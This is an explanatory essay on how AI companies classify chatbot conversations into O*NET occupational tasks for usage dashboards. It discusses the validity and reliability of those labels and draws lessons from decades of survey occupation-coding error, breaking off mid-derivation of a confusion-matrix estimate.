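# How valid is it to classify AI conversations into occupational task categories?

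## What task dashboards report and what validity means

Since early 2025, several AI companies have published statistics drawn from what people type into their chatbots. Usually, a language model reads each conversation and matches it to an entry in a standard list of work tasks, most often O*NET, a database sponsored by the US Department of Labor. The matched entry is the conversation's task label, and the percentage of conversations under each label is its task share. A usage dashboard is a set of task shares that a company publishes, usually more than once. The companies offer these dashboards to economists and policymakers who want to know how AI is changing work.

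In February 2025, Handa, Tamkin and colleagues reported in *Which Economic Tasks are Performed with AI?* that computer and mathematical occupations accounted for 37.2 percent of queries to Claude, Anthropic's chatbot. Those occupations make up 4 percent of US employment, according to the June 2026 edition of Anthropic's Economic Index.

A reader can rely on the 37.2 percent only if the sample represents the kind of use that interests them and the language model chose, most of the time, a task that a careful person would also have chosen. Handa and colleagues classified one million conversations from free and individual paid accounts, left out business customers, and tried to screen out conversations unrelated to any occupational task, so the percentage describes what remained. Anyone who takes the figure to mean that programmers send more than a third of Claude's queries is also assuming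 that the users in those conversations are programmers. Handa and colleagues do not claim this, and they give the example of a nutrition question, which may come from a dietitian or from someone looking for personal dietary advice.

### O*NET and the occupation codes beneath it

The Standard Occupational Classification (SOC) is the US government's system of occupation codes. Agencies use the 2018 version to place every worker in one of 867 detailed occupations. These are grouped into 459 broad occupations, then 98 minor groups, then 23 major groups, such as "Computer and Mathematical Occupations" (*Standard Occupational Classification*, federal data catalog).

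O*NET builds on the SOC codes, splits some of them into narrower occupations, and describes the work people do in each. The current release, O*NET 31.0 of August 2026, lists 1,016 occupations and 18,838 task statements, which are short descriptions of duties. Each task belongs to exactly one occupation, according to O*NET's *Task Statements* page. A task is "core" if its relevance is at least 67 percent and its mean importance rating is at least 3.0, and "supplemental" otherwise.

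A second structure groups tasks across occupations. Tasks are grouped into detailed work activities (DWAs), DWAs into intermediate work activities (IWAs), and IWAs into 41 generalized work activities. According to the data dictionary that O*NET (2026) published in May, each DWA and each IWA has one parent, but a task can have several. The current release contains 24,087 links between tasks and DWAs, well over one per task.

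For example, O*NET OnLine's *Occupation keyword search* lists "Prepare, rewrite and edit copy to improve readability" among editors' tasks and "Edit written materials", the natural parent of that task, among their detailed activities. Singulariki, a third-party site that republishes O*NET data, traces that activity upward on its page *Edit written materials* and covers the next level up on *Edit written materials or documents*.

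| Level | Entries | The editing example | Occupations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task statement | 18,838 | Prepare, rewrite and edit copy | 1 (Editors) |
| Detailed work activity | 2,087 | Edit written materials | 13 |
| Intermediate work activity | 332 | Edit written materials or documents | 20 |
| Generalized work activity | 41 | Making Decisions and Solving Problems | About 900 have a rating on it |

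There are two ways to add up task labels. Handa and colleagues went from task to occupation to SOC major group, so a conversation about a bug in a script counts toward the 37.2 percent. This method attaches an occupation to every label, even when nothing in the conversation points to one. Handa and colleagues concede that many tasks look alike across occupations. A request to tidy up a paragraph, for example, could match a task of editors, technical writers or several other groups. The other method groups tasks by work activity, which avoids this false precision but drops the occupation. "Edit written materials or documents" is a generic task, meaning a category that names a basic activity found in many jobs, and its share covers 20 occupations. Few readers would guess that the top-level category "Making Decisions and Solving Problems" includes copy-editing.

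### The main dashboards and studies

The Anthropic Economic Index began with the Handa study. The release log of its public dataset (Anthropic, 2025) lists further editions in March and September 2025 and in January and March 2026, and the June 2026 report followed. Anthropic last updated the dashboard on June 26, 2026. In the March 2026 edition, Anthropic (2026) states that the index is meant to give "researchers and policymakers" time to prepare, and the company's *Economics* team page adds workers and employers to the audience. The June edition replaced seven-day samples with continuous sampling and reported chat separately from API traffic. Anthropic explained that it revised its methods because Claude sessions increasingly consist of long tasks carried out by agents, so chat transcripts no longer fully capture how people use AI.

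OpenAI's economists published a large study of ChatGPT use in 2025 and now run a data series named Signals. The current version, OpenAI's *Signals individual data* (2026), is dated October 26, 2026 and uses a sample of messages sent between July 2024 and September 2026. It covers only plans that individuals manage and excludes enterprise accounts and Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, so OpenAI warns that it probably underrepresents business and technical use. The page does not show monthly shares by IWA, but anyone can download them. In *OpenAI Signals v3.0*, Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues (2026) invite researchers to use the data under an open license. Signals counts messages, whereas Handa and colleagues counted conversations. A long debugging session therefore counts for more in Signals, and the two companies' percentages are not directly comparable even where the categories match.

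Microsoft has published a study with scores rather than a running dashboard. *Working with AI* (Tomlinson, Jaffe and colleagues, 2025) analyzed 200,000 US conversations with Bing Copilot, the company's free chatbot, from January to September 2024. Half were a uniform sample, and the other half were conversations that users had rated with a thumbs up or down. The study matched each conversation to every IWA that applied and combined the results into an "AI applicability score" for each occupation. This is a type of exposure score, which measures how much AI could affect an occupation's work or is already used in it. The applicability score counts the activities for which people use Copilot more than trivially, and adjusts for how often Copilot completes the task, how much of the activity it covers, and how important the activity is to the occupation.

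Google is the newest entrant, having released *Google's AI & Economy ATLAS v1.0* on July 23, 2026. Iscenko, Strand and colleagues (2026) grouped 14.7 million interactions from two weeks in April into clusters and mapped the clusters to over 800 occupations and 4,000 tasks. Only 14 percent of the conversational use was work-related. They wrote the report for economists, researchers, policymakers and industry experts, and describe this version as an early snapshot that they intend to refine.

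### Four claims that one label might support

Suppose someone pastes a paragraph into a chatbot and asks for a smoother version. The classifier (the language model, prompt and procedure that together assign labels) puts the conversation under the editors' task above. A reader could make at least four claims from that label, each requiring more evidence than the one before.

The most modest claim is that the text is about editing prose. Supporting it requires showing only that competent readers would put the conversation in the same category.

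Classifying a conversation as editing does not show that somebody did editing work. Handa and colleagues could not observe whether users pasted Claude's output into a document, checked it or ignored it. Iscenko and colleagues acknowledge that ATLAS does not capture the final product the user is working toward. It is also not always clear which activity counts as the work. Tomlinson and colleagues labeled the user's goal and the AI's action separately, and in 40 percent of conversations the two sets of activities did not overlap. For example, when someone asks how to clear a paper jam, the user is operating office equipment and the chatbot is giving instruction. A dashboard with one label per conversation can record only one of these. Nor is it always clear whether the work was part of a job. OpenAI and Google both use classifiers to separate work from personal use, but *Applicability vs.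 job displacement* says this separation is very difficult or nearly impossible for Microsoft's data.

Claiming that an editor did the work requires evidence of the person's occupation beyond the topic of the conversation. It is easy to infer the occupation from the topic without noticing. Anthropic's June 2026 report finds that work conversations shift toward the tasks of higher-wage occupations on nights and weekends, and suggests that people in those occupations may be more likely to work outside normal hours. But Anthropic also acknowledges there that it cannot conclusively identify users' jobs. Its survey gives another reason for caution, since managers made up 23 percent of the Claude users who responded, but management tasks accounted for only 4 percent of sessions. Respondents are self-selected and the survey analysis drops infrequent users, so the two percentages do not describe quite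 the same people. Still, such a wide gap fits Anthropic's reading that managers use Claude largely for things other than managing.

The last kind of claim is about consequences, such as that demand for editors will fall, or that a dangerous kind of use is spreading and calls for safeguards. These claims need evidence on employment, productivity or harm, which a count of conversations does not provide. Windows Central's *AI threatens to eliminate 40 job roles, according to Microsoft's latest research* (2025) turned Microsoft's ranking of jobs by AI applicability into a forecast of job losses. The researchers replied that their study "does not draw any conclusions about jobs being eliminated". Similarly, when OpenAI's February 2026 release showed a declining share of work messages on consumer ChatGPT, Axios' *More personal ChatGPT use could boost ads* (2026) presented the trend as good news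 for the company's advertising plans.

### Reliability, validity and how to measure agreement

A label is reliable if a second person, or a second run of the same classifier, assigns it to the same conversation. A reliable label can still be incorrect. For example, a classifier that labeled every request for an omelette recipe as chefs' work would be perfectly reliable, but anyone who used it to estimate how many chefs use chatbots would get a very inaccurate number.

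Construct validity is the degree to which a measure captures the concept it is named after. The skill labels used by Handa and colleagues show how a measure can fall short. Besides tasks, they labeled each conversation with the O*NET skills that Claude's replies exhibited, and "Active Listening" was the second most common of 35. They attributed this to Claude's default habit of rephrasing what users write and asking clarifying questions. The classifier may well have detected a real and stable conversational mannerism, but this mannerism doesn't show that people came to Claude to be listened to.

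A researcher can also compare labels with a separate record of the same thing, such as a user's job title on file or a worker's own account of the week. This comparison is useful only to the extent that the record is independent of the labels. Tomlinson and colleagues found a correlation of 0.73 between their applicability scores and earlier predictions of which occupations language models would affect. That is encouraging, but both sets of numbers start from O*NET's descriptions of occupations rather than from observations of people at work. If O*NET describes an occupation badly, both can be wrong in the same direction.

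A dashboard is valid for a particular use if its evidence is good enough for the conclusion or decision at hand, so it can be valid for one use and not for another. The shares it reports can be enough to show that coding is a large part of Claude use but far too weak to decide which occupations should get retraining money. Iscenko and colleagues make a similar distinction when they warn that findings about narrow occupations are more uncertain than trends across major occupational groups.

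For reliability, the most common statistic is Cohen's kappa, which the psychologist Jacob Cohen introduced in 1960. It corrects for the agreement that two raters would reach by luck:

κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

Here pₒ is the proportion of cases on which the raters agree, and pₑ is the proportion on which they would agree by chance, given how often each rater uses each category. A kappa of 1 is perfect agreement, 0 is chance-level agreement, and a negative value is worse than chance. For example, two people might sort 100 conversations into "editing" and "not editing".

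| | Rater B: editing | Rater B: not editing |
|---|---|---|
| Rater A: editing | 20 | 10 |
| Rater A: not editing | 10 | 60 |

They agree on 80 of the 100, so pₒ is 0.80. Each chooses "editing" 30 percent of the time. By chance, they would both choose it with probability 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.09 and both reject it with probability 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.49, so pₑ is 0.58. Kappa is then 0.22 / 0.42, or about 0.52.

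The correction matters most for rare categories. If each rater labels three of the 100 conversations as editing, and only one conversation gets that label from both, they still agree on 96 conversations, but kappa is only about 0.31. Task labels are nearly always rare. Raters who must accept or reject each of 332 IWAs for a conversation will all reject almost all of them, so raw agreement above 90 percent is weak evidence that a classifier works.

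Kappa summarizes all disagreement in one number, so it doesn't show which categories the classifier confuses. A confusion matrix shows this in a table with a row for each true category and a column for each label. Each cell gives how often the classifier assigns that label to conversations in that category. Correct labels lie on the diagonal. The other cells show, for instance, whether the classifier tends to label editing conversations as teaching, and whether it mislabels equally many teaching conversations as editing. If the two kinds of error are equal in number, they cancel, and the shares stay about right even though many individual labels are wrong. Otherwise, one category's share is too high and the other's is too low.

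Filling in the table requires knowing the true categories, and somebody has to judge those for real conversations. Iscenko and colleagues partly avoided this by having Gemini models write synthetic examples from known O*NET categories and measuring how often their pipeline recovered the category. These examples start from the taxonomy's wording, so they are probably easier to classify than what people actually type.

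## How a conversation becomes a task label

A classifier's errors depend on the text it receives, the categories it can choose from and the instructions its designers wrote. Anthropic, Microsoft, OpenAI and Google have all documented these choices, which differ at nearly every step. This section uses an invented conversation to illustrate the differences.

A teacher has a spreadsheet of grades for 28 students and asks a chatbot how to compute a weighted average for each student. The chatbot gives a formula. The teacher replies that it returns an error, and the chatbot corrects it. In a third message, the teacher asks for a short note to the parents of students who are failing, and the chatbot writes one.

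### Anthropic: down a tree of tasks

The full list of nearly 20,000 task statements did not fit in Claude's context window (the amount of text a model can process at once), so Handa and colleagues organized the statements into a tree.

An embedding model first turned each task statement into a list of 768 numbers, with similar numbers for statements with similar meanings. An algorithm used these numbers to divide the statements into groups of about 40, and Claude proposed broader tasks for each group. Claude then removed duplicates, assigned every statement to the broader task that fit it best, and renamed the broader tasks to match the statements assigned to them. The finished hierarchy has 12 tasks at the top, 474 in the middle and 19,530 at the bottom. Only the bottom level comes from O*NET. Claude created the other two, which follow neither the SOC nor O*NET's hierarchy of work activities.

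Before a conversation enters the tree, it has to pass a screen. The researchers had a small model, Claude 3.5 Haiku, answer yes or no to the question "Does the conversation possibly involve an occupational task?" The word "possibly" makes the screen broad, and 23 percent of the conversations that passed turned out not to be work. The researchers kept these, reasoning that most still corresponded to something people do for a living. Planning a vacation, for example, corresponds to a travel agent's task. The study's task shares therefore describe conversations that resemble paid work, including many that were not part of anyone's job.

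Claude then picks one of the 12 top-level tasks, one of the tasks beneath it, and finally one O*NET statement. At each level, its instructions are to identify the task the assistant performed, choose the most relevant option if several apply, and copy its answer exactly from the list. There is no "none of these" option, so a conversation that wrongly passes the screen still gets a label, however badly it fits. Claude also can't go back to correct an early mistake. If it picks the information technology branch for the teacher's conversation, it will probably never see the statements about keeping student records.

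Later editions of Anthropic's index still match usage to occupation-specific tasks, according to Tomlinson and colleagues. The 2026 work added exposure scores for occupations and estimates of whether Claude succeeded. Both build on the task labels, so any errors in the labels carry over to them.

### Microsoft: 332 yes-or-no questions

Tomlinson and colleagues considered every IWA for every conversation, which avoids the wrong-branch problem. GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, read the whole conversation and wrote two short summaries in the style of an IWA, one of what the user was trying to do and one of what the chatbot did. It then reworded each summary four times. For each summary, the researchers compared the embeddings of all five phrasings with those of the 332 IWA titles and ranked the titles by average similarity, so that one odd phrasing would not decide the order.

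GPT-4o judged whether each IWA in the ranking matched the conversation, in batches of 20, which took 17 prompts for the user's goal and another 17 for the AI's action. The team had planned to judge only the most similar IWAs. When they decided to judge all of them, they kept the ranked order because grouping similar IWAs brought GPT-4o's labels closer to human ones. On average, a conversation received about three labels for the user's goal and six for the AI's action. The study does not filter out non-work conversations first, since a conversation unrelated to any work activity should match no IWA.

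Microsoft has since applied a slightly reduced version of this method to its business customers' conversations. In *AI in the Enterprise*, Counts, Chen and colleagues (2026) classified 105,000 conversations with M365 Copilot, the assistant built into Microsoft's office software. They judged only the 20 highest-ranked IWAs and used a different model, GPT-4.1-mini. Conversations averaged 1.68 labels for the user's goal and 3.26 for the AI's action, a little over half the earlier numbers. The shorter list of candidates may explain some of the drop, but the model and the users also changed, so it is impossible to say how much.

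### OpenAI: one message at a time

OpenAI's economists also work with the 332 IWAs, but they label individual messages. In their 2025 study of ChatGPT use, GPT-5 assigned a user's message to a single IWA after reading it and up to ten earlier messages in the conversation. They used a separate prompt to classify whether the message was for work. The model received no information about the user's education or occupation.

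This was a compromise. Some people use a single ongoing conversation for everything, and no one label could describe it. But a message like the teacher's complaint about an error is hard to understand without the messages before it.

Tomlinson and colleagues note that *How Organizations Use AI* (Chatterji, Holtz and colleagues, 2026) also classifies by work activity, so the choice of IWAs over occupation-specific tasks extends to OpenAI's research on organizations.

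### Google: labels for clusters

Google's procedure starts with a stricter test than Anthropic's. Iscenko and colleagues used a Gemini model to identify conversations that involved a task performed as part of active employment, excluding job hunting, interview preparation and academic study. They classified all other conversations using the activity categories of the American Time Use Survey. A conversation about planning a family vacation therefore counts toward a travel agent's task in Anthropic's data but toward a personal activity in Google's.

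Gemini next summarizes each work conversation, and clustering software groups similar summaries. The final dataset has 14.7 million interactions in 550,407 clusters, or about 27 per cluster. Gemini writes a description of each cluster, the classifier assigns a task to that description, and every conversation in the cluster gets that task as its label.

This protects privacy, because the model that chooses the task receives only a summary of summaries, not anyone's words. It also discards detail, so if the teacher's request lands in a cluster mostly of bookkeepers' questions about spreadsheet formulas, it will count as bookkeeping. ATLAS also leaves out file attachments, so if the teacher uploads the gradebook without describing it, the best evidence of what the spreadsheet is for is missing.

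Google also reverses the order of Anthropic's choices. Handa's team found the task first and then looked up the occupation. In ATLAS, Gemini picks a group of occupations, then an occupation in that group, then one of that occupation's tasks. It has to choose an occupation before a task, even when the description of the cluster gives no hint of one. Iscenko and colleagues sorted the occupations into 34 groups of their own because they found that going through all the levels of the SOC created too many chances for error. They also shuffled the options every time to keep the model from favoring some because of their position in the list.

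### The teacher's conversation in three procedures

The labels in this table are plausible illustrations, not output from the actual systems.

| Procedure | What gets a label | Plausible labels | What the dashboard counts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handa and colleagues | The whole conversation | Diagnosing and resolving software problems | One conversation under a computer support task |
| Tomlinson and colleagues | The user's goal and the AI's action, separately | Goal: keeping records, resolving computer problems, writing to parents. Action: advising on the use of technology, writing correspondence | A third of a conversation for each goal, half for each action |
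| OpenAI's 2025 study | Each of the three messages | Analyzing data; resolving computer problems; writing correspondence | Three messages under three IWAs |

A careful person could defend every label in the table. But in the first row, the conversation counts as evidence about computer support, and the note to the parents is left out. In the third row, the note makes up a third of the dashboard's count.

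The first row could also have been labeled differently. If Claude had given more weight to the grades than to the formula, it might have chosen a teacher's record-keeping task, and the conversation would have counted toward education instead of computing. For foreign language and literature teachers, Handa and colleagues report AI use for planning course content but not for maintaining student records. Teachers may not use Claude for records, or they may do so in conversations that the classifier assigns to spreadsheet and software tasks.

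### Messages, conversations, accounts and agent sessions

Counting conversations gives more weight to people who often start new ones, just as counting messages gives more weight to long exchanges. Handa and colleagues worried that programmers might start a new conversation for every bug, so they recounted their data by the number of accounts behind each task. The results for broad occupational groups changed very little, which makes it unlikely that a few heavy users produced the large share for computing. But the check covers only broad groups, and it does not show what would happen if Anthropic counted messages, as OpenAI does.

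For a second classification, by type of request, Counts and colleagues combined the two units. They drew one user message at random from each conversation and gave the classifier three others as context, so that a message like "give me 10 more" would make sense. Each conversation counts once, but over many conversations the labels reflect everything people asked for. The teacher's conversation would have a one-in-three chance of counting as writing.

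Conversations are harder to count when software calls a model directly through an API. Google's API logs have no identifier that ties requests into conversations, so Iscenko and colleagues count each request and its response as one interaction. A program that sends 200 requests to process 200 invoices counts as 200 interactions, while the teacher's whole exchange in the Gemini app counts as one. This affects any share that combines the products, because nearly 99 percent of the API requests were for work, compared with 13 percent of the conversations in each of Google's two chat products. The researchers sampled about five million interactions from each product and weighted them by actual volume, which corrects for the sampling but not for counting single requests in one product and whole conversations in the others.

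Agents make the problem worse because a single instruction might lead to several hours of reading files, writing code, running tests and drafting a report. One label for the whole session leaves most of that work unrecorded, but labeling every step fills the dashboard with activities that nobody asked for individually, such as searching for files. Anthropic's June 2026 report, which revised the company's methods because of agents, still expresses results as shares of sessions, so an afternoon of agent work can count as much as a question about a formula.

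### One label or several

When each conversation gets only one label, activities that are usually secondary, such as checking a figure or writing a covering note, will almost never be counted, even if they occur in a great many conversations. Their shares then come out too low, and a larger sample doesn't reduce the error. Handa and colleagues tried allowing up to three tasks per conversation, found the results "qualitatively similar" and kept the single label for simplicity.

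When a conversation has several labels, Tomlinson and colleagues divide it equally among them, separately for the user's goal and the AI's action. With two labels, for example, each gets half a conversation. This keeps conversations with many labels from counting more than others, but it gives a passing remark the same weight as the main request. It also makes each activity's share depend on how many other labels the model assigns. If a new model added two labels to every writing conversation, the share for writing would fall even if people did the same things as before.

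The divided counts also show how much of a sample goes unlabeled. For a sample of 105,000 M365 Copilot conversations, Counts and colleagues report totals equivalent to 70,068 conversations for user goals and 86,361 for AI actions. The rest matched no activity or only activities too rare to keep. The shares of user goals therefore exclude a third of the sample, and the shares of AI actions exclude less than a fifth.

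### The user's goal or the AI's action

Tomlinson and colleagues at Microsoft found that the user's goals and the AI's actions had no IWA in common in 40 percent of conversations. In 96 percent, more IWAs belonged to only one side than to both. The most common user goals involved learning and communicating, while the most common AI actions had names beginning with verbs such as "provide", "explain", "teach" and "assist". A dashboard built on AI actions would therefore make a chatbot look like a trainer or a help desk, while one built on user goals from the same conversations would show people doing research and writing.

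When a dashboard gives each conversation a single label, readers can tell only from the labeling prompts whether it records what the user wanted or what the assistant did. Handa and colleagues asked Claude which task the assistant performed. Somerstep, Guha and colleagues (2026), in *The Open Source Economic Index of AI Adoption and Capability*, set out to replicate the company studies with WildChat, a public collection of ChatGPT conversations. They told their model to summarize what the user wanted and disregard the assistant's response. Google's summaries describe the broader professional task that the request probably contributes to. For the teacher's first message, these instructions would probably produce "explaining a formula", "getting a formula" and "grading students", respectively. All three projects publish their results as use of O*NET tasks.

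Whether to classify a conversation by the user's goal or the chatbot's actions depends on the purpose. The actions are better for learning which activities a chatbot can carry out, and the goals are better for learning which kinds of work people are getting help with.

### How close a match has to be

Tomlinson and colleagues told GPT-4o to accept a user goal only if the conversation gave "direct evidence" that the user was personally trying to do that activity. A person who asks for technical support is resolving a technical problem, not providing support. If an IWA involves helping customers, the conversation must include evidence that the user is trying to help a customer. This rule helps prevent labels based on topic alone, but it can miss activities that users leave unstated because they seem obvious. For example, a teacher who asks about "a weighted average in column F" and never mentions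 students has given no direct evidence of teaching.

Somerstep and colleagues took the opposite approach. They had a model screen about 1.7 million English conversations for relevance to work, professional tasks or career activities, which left 789,768. They then used embeddings to find the three O*NET tasks closest to a summary of each user's request. Another model, GPT-4o-mini, decided which of the three to keep. They instructed it to "Be INCLUSIVE" and to reject only tasks with "NO conceivable connection" to the summary. As an example of a good match, the prompt pairs calculating an equilibrium constant in chemistry with calculating amounts of chemicals.

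The researchers gave these instructions because the summaries are brief and in plain language, whereas O*NET describes work in formal terms, so a strict reader might reject correct matches. With these instructions, the filter accepted about 71 percent of the tasks that the embeddings had proposed. It kept at least one task for 85 percent of the conversations and all three for 53 percent. The proposed tasks were the three closest out of many thousands, so a high acceptance rate is not proof of error. But it does mean that the embeddings determined the labels more than the language model did.

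One of the index's results shows how a loose match can mislead. Somerstep and colleagues found more use in protective service occupations, which include police officers and firefighters, than Anthropic had. They trace this to translation, which is one of that group's tasks. People who ask ChatGPT to translate something can therefore raise the apparent use of AI in police work. Under a rule like Microsoft's, a translation request would match a police-specific activity only if it showed some sign of police work, though it would still match a general activity such as translating.

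The strictness of the first screen matters just as much. Somerstep and colleagues' relevance prompt gives a question about risk factors for a heart condition as an example of a "yes", because healthcare professionals might need the answer. By that standard, 47 percent of the WildChat conversations were relevant to work. Google required active employment, which left 14 percent of its Gemini chats. The two percentages measure different things, though the gap between them is also partly due to differences between WildChat and Gemini users.

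### What privacy thresholds remove

Companies suppress small categories so that nobody can learn about an individual from the published data. Handa and colleagues dropped every task with fewer than 15 conversations or fewer than five accounts. Counts and colleagues required at least five users from five different customer organizations for any figure. Iscenko and colleagues discarded clusters with fewer than ten users before assigning tasks to them, and applied the same minimum to every later breakdown, such as by occupation within a country.

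These thresholds hardly affect the large shares, since 15 conversations are 0.0015 percent of a sample of one million. They affect claims about how many tasks AI has reached much more, because most O*NET tasks are rare in chat data. In an additional analysis of 2.8 million conversations, Handa and colleagues found less than 20 percent of all O*NET tasks. For the other tasks, a reader cannot tell whether nobody used Claude for them, too few people did to meet the threshold, or the classifier chose a similar task instead. Specialized work that only a handful of accounts do will be missing even if they do it every day.

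A fixed minimum also makes the results depend on the sample size. Suppose one conversation in 100,000 concerns a certain task. In a sample of one million, the task comes up about ten times, which is below the minimum of 15. In a sample of two million, it comes up about 20 times and, if enough accounts are involved, appears in the data. If a company doubles its sample between two editions, AI will seem to have spread to new tasks even if usage hasn't changed.

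The minimums that researchers set for analytical reasons have a similar effect. Tomlinson and colleagues count an IWA as covered if it makes up at least 0.05 percent of activity. Counts and colleagues used the same cutoff to exclude activities that the classifier had detected by mistake, which left 169 of the 332 IWAs in their main dataset. To show how much the cutoff matters, Tomlinson's team calculated the share of workers who have at least half of their tasks, weighted by importance, represented in the Copilot data. That share was about 0 percent with a cutoff of 1 percent of chat activity and about 100 percent with a cutoff of 0.01 percent.

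## What studies of occupation coding found

For decades, survey agencies have asked people what work they do and had trained coders match the free-text answers to the closest entry in a list of occupations. Coders usually know more about the person than a chat reveals, so their error rates suggest how much accuracy to expect when someone uses a task label as evidence of a user's occupation.

Surveys usually ask people to summarize their job in their own words and then describe its main tasks, according to *The Impact of Question Framing on the Performance of Automatic Occupation Coding* (2025). Many surveys also ask what the employer makes or does. A coder then assigns the job a number whose digits run from general to specific. The first digit stands for one of roughly ten broad groups, and a three- or four-digit code stands for one of several hundred occupations. Two coders can therefore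 agree on the first digit but disagree on the three-digit code.

### Several coders, one answer

*How Standardized is Occupational Coding?* (Massing, Wasmer and colleagues, 2019) compared the codes that several agencies in Germany gave to the same survey answers. The answers came from the 2010 German General Social Survey and the field test of an international study of adult skills in the same year. At four digits, kappa between agencies was only about 0.5. Two coders rarely agree by chance when there are hundreds of categories, so the agencies chose different codes for about half of the answers. Some of the differences were systematic. The agencies also disagreed about which answers were too vague to code, although they classified only 1.8 to 4.9 percent that way.

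Massing and colleagues also converted the codes into scores for occupational status, which were much more reliable, at 0.82 to 0.90, probably because agencies that disagree about an occupation tend to choose two of similar status. In chat data, an average wage or exposure score might likewise remain accurate despite labeling errors that would distort a list of the most common tasks, provided that the tasks the classifier confuses have similar scores.

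Other European checks found errors even in broad occupational groups. Belloni, Brugiavini and colleagues, in *Measuring and Detecting Errors in Occupational Coding*, used software to recode 2,790 job descriptions from Dutch participants in a survey of people aged 50 and over, and an expert handled the cases where the software's result was uncertain. The new codes differed from the published ones at the first digit, the broadest level, for 28 percent of last jobs and 30 percent of current jobs. They treat their coding as the benchmark because the expert had better tools, including a list of 4,705 job titles, but some of the differences may be the expert's mistakes. They also cite a 1997 review by Peter Elias, who found that agreement above 75 percent was hard to obtain at three digits.

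Official US figures look far better. In *Evaluating Interviewer Style for Collecting Industry and Occupation Information*, Cantor and Esposito reported a "verification rate" of 95 percent for the Current Population Survey (CPS), the monthly household survey behind the US unemployment rate. Two more coders classified a sample of cases, and a case passed if the original coder agreed with at least one of them. Coders were marked down whenever they disagreed with the majority, and nobody checked whether the majority was right.

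Cantor and Esposito played recordings of 33 interviews to nine coders and expected many complaints about questions that interviewers had failed to ask. Instead, the coders mostly approved of the interviews and tended to discourage follow-up questions. Some said that asking about a person's main activities did as much harm as good, because the activities often conflicted with the job title. The coders needed to match their colleagues' codes, so an ambiguity that never came up was not a problem for them.

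Extra detail can lower agreement between coders. Conrad, Couper and Sakshaug (2016), in *Classifying Open-Ended Reports*, found that pairs of CPS coders agreed less often on longer job descriptions, and Massing and colleagues found the same in the German data. In an experiment by Conrad and colleagues, longer descriptions reduced agreement when the occupational term was easy to classify and slightly increased it when the term was difficult. Coders who explained their reasoning aloud were using informal rules based on superficial features of the text. Coders who share a rule will agree more often even if the rule is poor.

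### Workers' answers and employers' records

Comparing coders shows whether they are consistent, but checking what workers say requires a separate source. Economists have known about large errors in occupation codes since at least Mellow and Sider (1983), who compared workers' answers with their employers' (Carrillo-Tudela, Darougheh and Visschers, 2025, *Confused about Careers?*). *Rising Occupational and Industry Mobility in the United States* (Kambourov and Manovskii, 2004) describes a more revealing experiment that Nancy Mathiowetz published in 1992.

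Interviewers asked employees of a large company about their occupations, and the researchers obtained the company's own descriptions of the same jobs. Coders compared each pair of descriptions side by side and judged that 12.7 percent of the pairs could not describe the same three-digit occupation. But when coders classified the two descriptions independently, the codes disagreed 48.2 percent of the time at three digits and 24.3 percent at one digit.

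Kambourov and Manovskii conclude that most of the error arises in coding, since workers and the company largely agreed about the jobs. The side-by-side test was lenient because it checked only whether the descriptions could share a code, so the gap probably overstates the coders' share of the error somewhat, but it is too large to dismiss. Checking chat labels against job titles on file is also complicated by coding error, because the titles have to be coded too and a mismatch could come from an error in either set of codes.

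### False changes of occupation

Coding errors distort results most visibly in surveys that interview the same people repeatedly. If a coder classifies a woman in the same job as a secretary one year and a legal clerk the next, she appears to have changed occupations.

Cantor and Esposito cite a 1975 analysis of the CPS in which 32 percent of workers had a different three-digit occupation code from one month to the next. When interviewers asked directly, only about 2.5 percent of workers reported a change. An analyst who read the original answers attributed about 70 percent of the code changes to wording, coding and other causes rather than a real change of occupation. The remaining code changes would mean that nearly 10 percent of workers changed occupation every month, about four times the share who reported doing so, so the analyst may still have counted too many changes as real.

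Even modest errors can produce such large numbers. Suppose that coders classify people correctly 90 percent of the time and that their errors in two interviews are independent. Both codes will be correct for only 81 percent of the people who stayed in their occupation. The other 19 percent will appear to have moved, unless the coders made the same mistake twice.

Kambourov and Manovskii could measure the effect because the Panel Study of Income Dynamics, a long-running US household survey, coded the same answers in two ways. The original coders handled each year separately and could not see how a person had described the job before. In the late 1990s, new coders used the paper records to code each person's answers for all years together. For 1976 to 1980, about 27 percent of workers appear to have changed occupation each year under the original two-digit codes, compared with about 14 percent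 under the new ones.

Coders who have just written down a code may be inclined to repeat it, which would hide real changes. Kambourov and Manovskii tested for this by looking at events that usually accompany a change of occupation. In the new codes, 80 percent of two-digit changes coincided with a new employer or a new position, compared with 56 percent in the original codes. If the new coders had been erasing changes indiscriminately, this percentage would not have risen so much.

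The original codes badly overstated the level of one-digit mobility but got the direction of the trend right. They showed mobility rising from 20 percent in 1969 to 27 percent in 1993, while the corrected series rose from 10 to 15 percent. Kambourov and Manovskii trust the uncorrected trend only on the assumption that the amount of coding error stayed constant. That assumption is risky for a dashboard whose operator replaces the language model between editions.

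### Showing respondents their earlier answers

Another way to prevent false changes is dependent interviewing, in which respondents are shown their previous job description and asked whether it still applies. The British Household Panel Survey asked people to describe their job from scratch every year until 2005. It switched to dependent interviewing in 2006, and from then on only people who said their previous description no longer applied had to give a new one.

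Perales (2014), in *How wrong were we?*, found that the percentage of British workers whose four-digit occupation code changed fell from about 40 percent a year in 2004–2005 to about 15 percent in 2007–2008. The fall happened mainly because the survey stopped asking every worker for a new job description each year. In a similar Australian survey that kept asking for new descriptions, the codes continued to show about 40 percent of workers changing occupation each year, but only about 20 percent said they had changed when asked directly.

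Some people may confirm an outdated description to save time, so part of the British fall could be real change that the new method missed. Perales's wage results suggest that the new method mostly removed noise. Workers usually change occupation for something better, so their wages should rise when they do. In 2004, wage growth was not detectably different for workers whose codes had changed. In 2008, a changed code went with a wage increase of 2 to 3 percent. Workers wrongly recorded as changing occupation had apparently hidden the effect in the earlier data.

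Confusing two similar occupations does little harm to an average status score, such as the German ones, but it can ruin an analysis of who changed occupations. The same risk applies to following individual chatbot accounts over time and counting how often they take up new kinds of work.

The switch also affected the British data. Mobility fell only slightly in 2006 and did not stabilize until 2008. The survey had no usable description from the year before for 18 percent of the relevant respondents. Another 1,359 people received a different detailed code in 2006 even though they had confirmed that their occupation had not changed.

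### Estimating the errors from the false changes

Carrillo-Tudela and colleagues turned the false changes into an estimate of the coders' confusion matrix, without knowing anyone's true occupation.

They used the CPS's switch to dependent interviewing in 1994. Before the switch, coders classified everyone's job anew each month. Afterwards, coders did so only for people who reported a new employer or new duties. The researchers took all the apparent moves under the old design and subtracted those of people who would still have been coded anew under the new one. The remaining moves were by people whose jobs had not changed, so they had to be false. The researchers did the same with another survey that had changed its design in 1986.

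A false move results from two rounds of coding, so the confusion matrix applies twice. If Γ is the confusion matrix and T is the matrix of apparent moves among people who stayed put, then

T = Γ × Γ

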